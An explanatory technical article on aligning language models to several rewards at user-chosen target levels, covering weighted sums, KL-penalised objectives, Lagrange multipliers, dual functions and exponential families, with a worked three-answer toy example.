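# Aligning language models to several rewards at target levels chosen by the user

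## What does it mean to set target reward levels for a language model?

A language model generates text one word or piece of a word at a time, sampling each from probabilities it learned in training. Alignment is further training or steering that brings its answers closer to what people want, such as being helpful, accurate and harmless. Developers commonly express each of these qualities as a reward, a number that a separate learned model assigns to an answer. When there is more than one reward, developers usually balance them by giving each a weight and training the model on the weighted total. The alternative is to set a target level for a reward, such as an average safety score of at least 0.8, and calculate the weights that bring the model to that level.

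Setting a target level is similar to setting a weight, because the level is eventually converted into a weight. But to set a level, the user needs to know what a score such as 0.8 means, whereas setting a weight requires knowing how the model will behave under it, which recent experiments suggest is hard to guess.

### Policies, rewards and the price of change

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard setup. It treats a language model as a *policy*, π, which assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to every possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. Aligning the model means shifting probability from some responses to others. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the policy before alignment. Developers have usually already fine-tuned it on good demonstrations, so it writes fluent and relevant text, an ability they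 would prefer to keep.

The rewards come from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers fit a *reward model* *r*(*x*, *y*) to a large collection of such choices. The fit rests on an assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the annotator's choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

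If two responses have equal scores, annotators should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one response scores a point higher, annotators should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. When several qualities matter, annotators compare the responses once for each quality, and developers fit a model to each set of choices. The comparisons don't determine where the zero of the scale lies, which makes it awkward to state a target level.

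Pushing a reward as high as it will go tends to backfire. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that maximises the score alone often does worse by the judgement itself. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

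This is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that the reference model seldom gives. The standard objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the expectation, and the divergence too, average over prompts, and the positive number β sets the price of each unit of divergence.

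A toy case with one prompt and three possible answers shows how the price works. The prompt could be a risky request, with answer A as full compliance, B as a partial and careful reply, and C as a refusal.

| Answer | Reference probability | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference average | | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Suppose helpfulness were the only reward. A policy that always gave A would raise the average from 1.3 to 2, at a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, much smaller than the gain of 0.7. With β at 1, the net value is 1.31, barely above the 1.3 of the unchanged model. So the same reward model yields very different policies depending on β, and this will matter for weights too.

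### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

With several rewards, most work on alignment folds them into one number, as the overview of methods in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) makes clear. The simplest folding is a weighted sum. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) gives it in a general form, with an unspecified penalty for departing from the reference model. If the penalty is the KL term above, the objective is

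$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Different weights should lead to different compromises, and the best compromises lie on the *Pareto front*. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, so moving along it to raise one reward means lowering another. In the toy case, the front is a straight line from "always A" (helpfulness 2, safety 0) to "always B" (1, 1), where helpfulness and safety add up to 2. The reference model lies below the line, at 1.3 and 0.5. A policy that gave A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 would score higher on both rewards, with 1.4 and 0.6, but its divergence from the reference would be about 0.33.

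Without the KL penalty, if *w* is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − *w* the weight on safety, A scores 2*w*, B scores 1, and C scores 1 − *w*. The best policy always gives A when *w* is above one half, for a safety of 0, and always gives B when *w* is between zero and one half, for a safety of 1. A user who wants safety of 0.8 can reach it only at the tie, where *w* is one half, and even there every point on the front has the same weighted sum, so maximizing the sum doesn't single out the point they want. Restoring the KL penalty smooths the jump, so intermediate levels do appear, but where they appear then depends on β and the reference probabilities as well as on *w*.

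*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the better-known geometrical objection that weighted sums cannot recover policies where the front bends inwards (is non-convex). The objection is correct but matters less for average rewards. If a policy may be any probability distribution over responses, mixing two policies can reach every point on the line between their average rewards, so the front cannot bend inwards. It can bend inwards when the comparison covers only the policies that a particular network and training method reach. The flat stretch in the toy case causes trouble even without an inward bend.

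Researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computing resources needed to let users choose weights. The direct method, training a model for each setting, requires one training run and one copy of the model per setting, according to *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026). In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and train a small value model for each reward, which predicts from an unfinished answer how well the finished one will score. At every step of generation, their procedure takes the most probable next tokens (the pieces of text that the model emits), computes a weighted sum of the predicted values for each token using the user's weights, and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly.

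*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the weights in the prompt. Its training method, MO-ODPO, draws random weights, places them before a prompt, samples two answers, and moves the model towards the answer with the higher weighted score. A single model thus learns to follow many settings. RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), needs the weights before training but does not need reward models. It uses the preference pairs for each objective to compute the direction in which that objective would change the model's parameters. Where the directions conflict, RACO corrects their weighted combination. It caps each objective's share in the correction at the user's weight, so that the correction does not favour an objective the user cares little about.

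### Why a weight does not fix a level

All these methods take the user's weights seriously. None of them tells the user in advance what scores will follow.

Part of the reason is the scale of the scores. In the toy case without the penalty, if the weight on helpfulness is 0.3, the best policy always gives B, and safety is 1. If the helpfulness scores are then multiplied by ten, A gets 20 and B gets 10. The answers and the weight are the same, but A now has a weighted total of 6 against 3.7 for B, so the best policy always gives A and safety falls to 0. Researchers often rescale scores to address this. Gupta and colleagues, for example, brought all their scores roughly into the range from 0 to 1.

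Putting rewards on a common range is not enough, because the spread of scores within that range also affects each reward's influence. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those whose total score is above the group's average. If helpfulness varies widely within the group and safety hardly varies, helpfulness almost entirely determines which answers are reinforced. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into programs, describes this problem in its appendix, where a high-variance reward can dominate the total even when the weights were meant to give the others substantial influence. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed standardising each reward within the group before applying the weights.

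Even with the rewards in comparable units, changing their weights did not have the expected effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, 85.6 per cent of its answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, exceeded the limit. With equal weights, the share fell to 2.1 per cent under GRPO and 0.2 per cent under their own method, GDPO. They then lowered the weight on length, expecting training to favour correctness over brevity. At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-long answers on AIME changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 under GDPO. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that brevity is much easier to learn than correctness, so the model learns to earn the length reward first at almost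 any weight. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, changing the weight had a more consistent effect, which fits this explanation.

Equal weights do not bring equal gains either. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of half a billion parameters on prompts written to provoke unsafe answers, giving equal weight to four scores, all between 0 and 1. Safety rose from 0.42 to 0.70, seven times the gain in meaningfulness, which rose from 0.61 to 0.65. The difference is not very surprising, since safety had started lowest and the prompts were chosen to test it.

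The effect of a weight also depends on how far the rewards conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured conflict as the share of response pairs in which the better response on one quality is the worse one on the other. In a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness conflicted on under 3 per cent of pairs, and training improved both at every weight they tried. Even with only a tenth of the weight on helpfulness, the helpfulness score rose from 0.621 to 0.702. Helpfulness and concision conflicted on 77 per cent of pairs, and the choice of weight produced a clear trade-off between them. Giving helpfulness a weight of 0.1 therefore does almost no harm when the other reward is correctness, but substantial harm when it is concision.

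The conflict rate was a poor guide in a second dataset, rated by GPT-4. No weight improved both qualities, even though the conflict rates were a moderate 16 to 19 per cent and the reference model's scores for the two qualities rose and fell together. Much of the apparent conflict seems to have come from long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated answers from the same trained models while limiting repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They could not tell whether the answers had improved or the reward model merely gave repetitive answers lower scores. They conclude that a weight is "a genuine steering dial, but it is not a promise". They trained each model only once, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, though the gap between the two datasets is large.

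Even the same method can respond differently to its weights in different studies. Gupta and colleagues tried 11 weight settings of MO-ODPO, in steps of 0.1, and found the results evenly spaced along the front. Carleton and colleagues used their own implementation to train other language models with MO-ODPO, and found that it sometimes matched or passed the front of MAVIS but was consistently far less steerable. They were comparing it with their own method, and the difference may be due to the models or the code. In any case, the balance a weight gives in one system is weak evidence of the balance it will give in another.

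With two rewards, users can choose weights by trying the 11 settings, measuring the scores and taking the setting that comes closest to what they want. This is sensible, and a developer who already has a steerable model may need nothing more. But the number of settings grows quickly with the number of rewards. In steps of a tenth, there are 11 settings for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, and someone has to measure them all again when the reward models or the method of generation change. Searching this way also supports the case for target levels, because a user who looks for a setting that gives safety of 0.8 had a level in mind from the start. Weights are still the more natural request when the user has no such level in mind and only wants more of one reward relative to another.

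### Floors, exact averages and single answers

"Safety of 0.8" can still mean several things. The commonest reading in the literature is a floor: maximise one reward, subject to the others reaching at least their stated levels on average. With *r*₀ for the reward to maximise and *b*ⱼ for the floor on reward *r*ⱼ, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_0] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_j] \ge b_j, \quad j = 1,\dots,m.$$

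Huang and colleagues state their floors as margins over the reference model. In the toy case, where the reference model averages 0.5 on safety, a floor of 0.8 means an improvement of at least 0.3. Flipping the sign of a cost, such as a harmfulness score, turns a ceiling on it into a floor. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) both use one primary reward and constrain the rest, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) has a single safety constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines floors and weights by setting minimum thresholds for some objectives and using the user's weights to trade off the others.

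A floor only matters if the policy would otherwise fall below it. This can happen even when the floor is below the reference average. In the toy case, maximising helpfulness pulls the policy towards A and lowers safety from 0.5, so a floor of 0.4 may well affect the result. Levels are *feasible* if some policy can meet them all together. For example, any policy with an average safety of 0.8 has an average helpfulness of at most 1.2, so no policy can combine that level of safety with a floor of 1.5 on helpfulness.

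A different request is for an exact average, with as little change to the model as possible. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) poses it this way. There is no reward to maximise. The user names some measurable features φᵢ of a text and the average μᵢ that each should have, and the solution is the policy closest to the original model among those that comply:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_i] = \mu_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,k.$$

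The paper's example requires every text to be about sports and half of the texts to mention a female character. An exact target suits proportions such as the second requirement, because a model that always mentioned a female character would miss the target by as much as one that never did. A floor makes more sense for qualities such as safety, where more is welcome, since an exact average of 0.8 in the toy case would rule out a model that was always safe.

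Whether a text is about sports is a yes-or-no feature, so its average can be 1 only if every text is about sports. The sports demand is therefore a condition on each text as well as on the average. In general, though, an average can meet a target even when some responses fall short of it. A user may instead want every response to reach the level, *r*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) ≥ *b*ⱼ. In the toy case that rules out A, whose safety score is 0, and helpfulness can then be no higher than 1. A floor of 0.8 on average safety allows A one time in five and helpfulness up to 1.2, but the extra 0.2 comes from unsafe answers. With many prompts, the average is also taken across prompts, so failures may be concentrated on one kind of question even when the overall average meets the floor. A target for each response also need not be a minimum. Rewards-in-Context, a method that Carleton and colleagues contrast with weight-based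 ones, annotates the prompt with the reward values that the answer should have and trains the model to produce answers that match.

The user in the toy case makes the first kind of request. Helpfulness should be as high as the penalty for moving away from the reference model allows, and safety should average at least 0.8. Since A is the only unsafe answer, the safety floor limits its probability to 0.2, down from 0.5 in the reference model. The floor doesn't determine whether A's probability should be lower still, or how to divide the remaining probability between B, which is more helpful, and C, which the reference model already gives a fifth of the time.

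## How does a target level become a weight on a reward?

A target level becomes a weight through Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. The technique replaces the minimum safety level with a bonus in the objective, equal to the safety score times a weight λ. With the right λ, the policy that maximises helpfulness plus this bonus is also the most helpful policy that meets the minimum. Finding the right λ is usually the hard part, because each trial value poses a new optimisation problem. The KL penalty removes most of this difficulty, because it gives an explicit formula for the best policy at every λ, using only the reference model and the scores of its answers.

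### A bonus in place of a floor

In the problem with floors, let *h*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) = *r*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) − *b*ⱼ be the amount by which an answer exceeds the target for reward *j*. The floor then requires *h*ⱼ to average at least zero. The *Lagrangian* adds these amounts to the objective, each with its own multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_j h_j\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

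Apart from a constant, this is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on *r*₀ and λⱼ on *r*ⱼ. Dividing the whole expression by 1 + Σλⱼ makes the weights sum to one, but it also divides β. For example, a single multiplier of 1 on safety is equivalent to a weight of one half on each reward with β halved. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* includes both the user's weights and the multipliers in a single sum.

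To find the best policy for a given λ, take a single prompt and write *s* for an answer's total score, *r*₀ + Σλⱼ*h*ⱼ. Since *s* equals β ln *e*^(*s*/β), the Lagrangian for that prompt rearranges into

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[s(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = \beta\ln Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

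where

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}, \qquad Z_\lambda(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so the maximiser is π_λ. This *tilted policy* multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the results to add up to one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats this closed form as a fundamental property of KL-penalised alignment.

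The target *b*ⱼ cancels out of the tilted policy, because it lowers the score of every answer by the same amount. A user's target therefore affects the model only through the multiplier λ, and two users with the same λ get the same policy regardless of how they arrived at it.

### The dual function

At the tilted policy the divergence term vanishes, which leaves β ln *Z*_λ(*x*). Averaging over prompts gives the *dual function*, the best value of the Lagrangian at each λ:

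$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\exp\left(\frac{r_0(x,y)+\sum_j\lambda_j h_j(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Huang and colleagues derive this from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan in probability theory, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the version for a single ceiling on harmfulness. The result no longer contains a maximisation over policies, so evaluating *D* requires only scores for the reference model's answers, not a trained model for each λ.

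The right multipliers are the ones that minimise *D*. One reason is that *D*(λ) is an upper bound on the original objective of any policy that meets the floors. Such a policy's average bonus is at least zero, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its original objective, and *D*(λ) is at least as high as its Lagrangian. Minimising *D* gives the tightest of these bounds.

A more practical reason comes from the slope. Differentiating the logarithm weights each *h*ⱼ by exactly the tilted probabilities, so

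$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial\lambda_j} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_j] - b_j.$$

The slope of *D* with respect to λⱼ is the achieved level minus the target. If the tilted policy falls short on safety, the slope is negative, and raising the multiplier lowers *D*. If the policy overshoots, the slope is positive, and lowering the multiplier lowers *D*. At a minimum with a positive multiplier, the slope must be zero, so the policy hits the target exactly. The minimum may also lie at λⱼ = 0, where the slope is zero or positive and the policy meets or exceeds the target without any bonus. So either the multiplier is zero or the policy is exactly at the target, a condition called *complementary slackness*.

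The second derivatives show that this search cannot get stuck:

$$\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial\lambda_i\,\partial\lambda_j} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)}\big(r_i(x,y),\,r_j(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

The curvature of *D* is given by a covariance matrix and is never negative in any direction, so *D* is convex and any local minimum is a global one. *D* has one variable per target, however large the language model is. With a single target, the achieved level never falls as λ rises, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses this to find the multiplier by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. With several targets, Huang and colleagues use gradient descent and reset any negative multiplier to zero. They prove that once the search is close to the solution, each step shrinks the error by a constant factor. Their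 proof bounds the curvature by *G*/β, where *G* is the largest size of the vector of constrained scores. Covariance is in squared units, so the bound should be *G*²/β, but the proof still works with that bound and a correspondingly smaller step.

The covariance is computed within each prompt and then averaged across prompts. A reward that varies between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt therefore has zero covariance, and no multiplier can change its average.

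Resetting negative multipliers to zero makes the target level a floor rather than an exact target. Without this step, if the unconstrained policy already exceeds the floor, the search will choose a negative multiplier and lower the reward to exactly the floor. Huang and colleagues criticise an earlier method for omitting the reset, since that method may then solve a different problem.

### The example solved

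In the toy case, with β at 1 and a multiplier λ on safety, the tilt multiplies the reference probability of A by *e*², of B by *e*^(1+λ), and of C by *e*^λ. The odds of a safe answer are therefore

$$\frac{0.3\,e^{1+\lambda}+0.2\,e^{\lambda}}{0.5\,e^{2}} \approx 0.275\,e^{\lambda}.$$

A floor of 0.8 requires odds of 4 to 1, so *e*^λ must be about 14.6 and λ about 2.68. The table shows the tilted policy at this multiplier and at four others. The last column gives the value of the dual function for a floor of 0.8.

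| λ | Probability of A | Safety | Helpfulness | KL divergence | *D*(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.74 | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.49 | 0.05 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 2.68 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

Bisection would find λ quickly even without the formula. Starting from the interval between 0 and 4, it would try 2 (safety too low), 3 (too high), 2.5 (0.77, too low) and 2.75 (0.81, too high). These four trials would narrow λ to between 2.5 and 2.75.

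The floor alone did not determine how far below 0.2 the probability of A should go, or how to share the rest between B and C. The solution keeps A at exactly 0.2, since lowering it further would reduce helpfulness to gain safety that the user did not request. It gives B a probability of 0.64 and C 0.16. In the reference model B is one and a half times as likely as C, and the tilt multiplies that ratio by *e* because B is one point more helpful. Helpfulness comes to 1.04. A policy that never gave C could reach 1.2 at the same level of safety, but removing C altogether would increase the divergence too much at this β.

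Helpfulness minus the penalty is 1.04 − 0.27 = 0.77, which is also the minimum of the dual function, so the smallest upper bound equals the true optimum.

Lower floors need smaller multipliers, and may need none. With a floor of 0.4, λ is 0.89. The policy already meets a floor of 0.2 when λ is zero. For that floor, a search that allowed negative values would return −0.09 and make the model slightly less safe than with no floor.

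The calculation also adjusts for the scale of the rewards, which fixed weights do not. If the helpfulness scores are ten times as large and β stays at 1, the multiplier rises from 2.68 to about 11.9, and safety remains at 0.8. The multiplier also depends on β. At a β of 0.1, the floor of 0.8 needs a multiplier of only 1.19, and moving safety from 0.2 to 0.8 takes a change in the multiplier from just 0.91 to 1.19. At a β of 1, the same move takes a change ten times as large. The minimisation finds the multiplier for a user who states a level, whereas choosing it by hand would mean searching for a narrow range whose position depends on β. A multiplier calculated for one β or reward model is therefore of little use with another.

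λ also depends on the prompts, because the dual function averages over them and has a single λ for all of them. Suppose half of the prompts are harmless, so every answer to them scores 1 on safety, and the other half resemble the toy prompt. An overall average of 0.8 then requires an average of only 0.6 on the risky prompts, and λ falls to 1.70. The model meets the floor while giving the unsafe answer to 40 per cent of the risky requests, and the user may be unhappy with that. One remedy is to calculate λ on the risky prompts alone.

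### The multiplier as a price

The optimal multiplier λ is the rate at which the best attainable objective, helpfulness minus the KL penalty, falls as the user raises the safety floor. Stanford CME 307's course notes on optimisation, *Lecture notes duality*, introduce multipliers as the price one would pay for a little more of a limited resource. Here the user gives up some of the objective for a little more safety. Raising the floor from 0.8 to 0.81 lowers the objective by about 0.027, close to a hundredth of the multiplier, 2.68. Less than half of that drop, about 0.012, is lost helpfulness, and the rest is a larger KL penalty for diverging further from the reference model. Reading λ as the helpfulness lost per point of safety therefore overestimates the loss.

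The weight rises with the floor, from 3.49 at 0.9 to 5.89 at 0.99, and each further tenfold cut in the share of unsafe answers adds about 2.3. The weight helps a user choose a level because it shows when a slightly lower floor would improve the objective considerably. Solving for the target level also produces the weight, whereas a user who chose the weight directly would learn the level only afterwards.

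The multiplier exists only if the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, a property known as *strong duality*. The usual guarantee is *Slater's condition*, which Huang and colleagues state as the requirement that some policy strictly exceed every floor. Boyd and Vandenberghe explain it with a picture in *Convex Optimization*. Adapted to floors, the picture shows each policy as a point, with its margin over the floor on one axis and its objective on the other, and everything worse on both is shaded in. The shaded region is convex, so a straight line touches it at the constrained optimum without cutting through it, and the line's slope corresponds to the multiplier. If some policy strictly exceeds the floor, the line cannot be vertical, so the multiplier is finite.

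The margin by which a policy exceeds the floor also limits how large the multiplier can be. Suppose that some policy has an objective of *J* and exceeds a single floor by ρ. Its Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier is *J* + λρ, which cannot be higher than the constrained optimum, and the constrained optimum cannot be higher than *D*(0), the best value without the floor. Hence

$$\lambda \le \frac{D(0)-J}{\rho}.$$

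In the toy case, the best policy that never gives A has an objective of about 0.02 and exceeds the floor of 0.8 by 0.2, so λ is at most 7.7. The true λ is about a third of that, but the bound is enough to start a bisection. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* searches an interval with a fixed upper end, and this bound is one way to choose that upper end.

Even when strong duality holds, more than one set of multipliers may work. Huang and colleagues prove that the multipliers are unique if no weighted combination of the constrained rewards reduces to a function of the prompt alone. This condition fails for two safety models if the second's score is always twice the first's. In the toy case, with floors of 0.8 on the first and 1.6 on the second, any non-negative λ₁ and λ₂ for which λ₁ + 2λ₂ equals 2.68 give the same result. The choice of multipliers doesn't affect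 the policy, because the objective is strictly concave and there is only one optimal policy. Latham and Moharrami (2026) note this for their version of the problem in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. But one shouldn't read much into the separate multipliers of two rewards that measure nearly the same thing.

### Which levels are feasible

For a single prompt, each answer is a point whose coordinates are its scores, and a policy's average scores are a weighted average of these points. The levels a policy can reach exactly therefore form the smallest convex shape containing all the answers. The lecture notes *Exponential Families and Graphical Models* prove for distributions in general that the set of attainable averages is convex. In the toy case, the shape is a triangle with corners at (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), where the first coordinate is helpfulness. Floors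 are feasible if some point in the shape meets or exceeds the floor on every constrained reward. With many prompts, the attainable averages are averages of points, one from each prompt's shape.

For one floor, the test is simple in principle, because the highest attainable level is the average score of the policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Latham and Moharrami turn this test into a certificate for the problem of maximising one group's reward while keeping a second group's average reward above a floor. They learn both rewards from comparisons. They then take the policy that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward for the second group, and subtract a bound on the estimation error from its average estimated reward. If the result is above the floor, Slater's condition holds with a margin of at least the difference, at the confidence level of the bound.

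The certificate relies on a finite list of answers. A developer who works with free text cannot search every possible answer for the best one, but can still prove feasibility by finding any policy that exceeds the floor, such as one that picks the best of a few dozen samples. Failure to find such a policy does not prove infeasibility, because a better answer may lie outside the samples.

Several floors may each be feasible alone but not together, like those of 0.8 on safety and 1.5 on helpfulness in the toy case. If each floor has a multiplier of *t*, the bonus for an answer is *t* × (helpfulness + safety − 2.3), where 2.3 is the sum of the floors. Helpfulness plus safety is 2 for A and B and 1 for C, so the bonus is at most −0.3*t* for every answer. The dual function *D* therefore falls by at least 0.3 for each unit increase in *t* and has no lower bound, which is a sign that the constrained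 problem has no solution. The equal weights prove it, because even the best answer has a lower weighted score than the targets. The CME 307 notes list such certificates of infeasibility among the main uses of duality.

When a request is infeasible, the optimiser's multipliers keep growing while the achieved levels stall. Stopping at some large value doesn't solve the problem, because the result will miss at least one floor. The weights along which the multipliers grow show which requests conflict. In the example, helpfulness and safety together can reach 2 and the user asked for 2.3, so the floors must come down by at least 0.3 in total.

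Multipliers can also keep growing when the requested level is at the edge of what is feasible. In the toy case, a safety floor of 1 is feasible because a policy can give only B and C, but no policy exceeds it, so Slater's condition fails. As λ grows, the dual function keeps falling towards about 0.015 without reaching a minimum. The tilted policy approaches the right answer as A's probability tends to zero, but no finite multiplier makes that probability exactly zero. A floor of 0.999 instead gives a manageable multiplier of 8.2.

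The reference model also limits which levels are feasible. The tilt multiplies probabilities, so an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, and a policy that gave it any probability would have infinite KL divergence. Latham and Moharrami suggest restricting the problem in such cases to the answers that the reference model can give, with no guarantee for the rest. Language models usually give every string of tokens some positive probability, so almost any level is feasible in principle. But a policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of one in a million has a KL divergence of 13.8, twenty times that of always giving A in the toy case. The large multipliers needed for such a policy depend on answers that the reference model almost never produces, which are hard to find by sampling.

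Finally, whether a floor is feasible depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which comparisons between answers don't determine. If all the safety scores in the toy case were 0.5 higher, a floor of 0.8 would correspond to only 0.3 on the original scale, and λ would drop from 2.68 to 0.44. Because Latham and Moharrami use an absolute floor, they require the user to state it on the reward model's own calibrated scale. A floor stated as a margin of 0.3 over the reference model gives λ = 2.68 on both scales, but the user then has to know how good the reference model is.

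### Exact levels and the smallest change

The same method solves the other request, for exact averages with as little change to the model as possible. There is no reward to maximise, so *r*₀ drops out, and β can be set to 1 because nothing competes with the divergence. The closest policy that meets the targets is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big).$$

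The distributions of this form, one for each choice of the multipliers, make up an *exponential family*. The multipliers can now be negative, because an exact target may lie below the reference model's average. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the principle behind the formula in 1957, which is to choose the least specific distribution consistent with known averages. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman applied this principle to pre-trained language models in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*.

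The main example is a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that writes short biographies. Only 7.4 per cent of them were about women, and the target was 50 per cent. For a single yes-or-no feature, the multiplier λ is the natural log of the factor by which the odds must rise. Here the odds of a biography about a woman must rise from 0.074/0.926 to 1, a factor of about 12.5, so λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.53. The tilt makes each biography of a woman 12.5 times as likely relative to each biography of a man. It leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone, so chemists, for example, remain as common among the women as before. The divergence from the original model is about 0.65, the lowest possible for a distribution in which half the biographies are about women.

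For the toy prompt, an exact safety of 0.8 requires the odds of a safe answer to rise from 1 to 4, so λ is ln 4, or about 1.39. A has a probability of 0.2, B 0.48 and C 0.32, and B and C keep their ratio from the reference model. Helpfulness is 0.88 and the KL divergence is about 0.19. Under the floor, with helpfulness in the objective, helpfulness was 1.04 and the KL divergence was 0.27.

The extra helpfulness comes with extra divergence, which a property of exponential families separates exactly from the divergence that the target requires. If a policy meets the targets exactly, its divergence from the reference model equals its divergence from the closest compliant policy plus the closest policy's own divergence from the reference model. This is called the *Pythagorean identity* because it resembles the theorem about right-angled triangles. Here it splits 0.27 into 0.19, the minimum for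 any policy with a safety of 0.8, and 0.08, which comes from favouring B over C.

Maximising a reward with a KL penalty and floors gives the same policy as maximising the penalised reward without floors, then finding the closest policy to the result that meets the floors. In the toy case, the unconstrained policy gives A 78 per cent of the time and makes B about four times as likely as C. Adding the floor cuts A to 20 per cent and leaves the ratio of B to C unchanged. A developer who already has a model tuned for helpfulness can therefore use it as the reference model, drop the helpfulness reward, and find the smallest change that meets the floor.

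The weight needed to reach a target depends on the other targets, so adding a target changes the weights on the earlier ones. If the user of the toy model wants helpfulness to average exactly 1 as well as safety to average 0.8, the probabilities have to be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The weight on helpfulness is then ln 2, about 0.69, and the weight on safety rises from 1.39 to 2.30, although the safety target is the same. The helpfulness reward favours A, so safety needs more weight to stay at 0.8. The user can still add targets one at a time, because finding the closest policy that meets the first target, and then the policy closest to that one that meets both, gives the same result as starting with both.

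When a target requires every text to have some feature, its multiplier tends to infinity and the formula filters out texts without that feature. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) require every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women. The exact solution discards biographies of non-scientists, then raises the probability of those about women until they make up half. When some targets require a feature in every text and others in only a share of texts, Khalifa and colleagues instead cap the multipliers at large finite values, which gives a good approximation.

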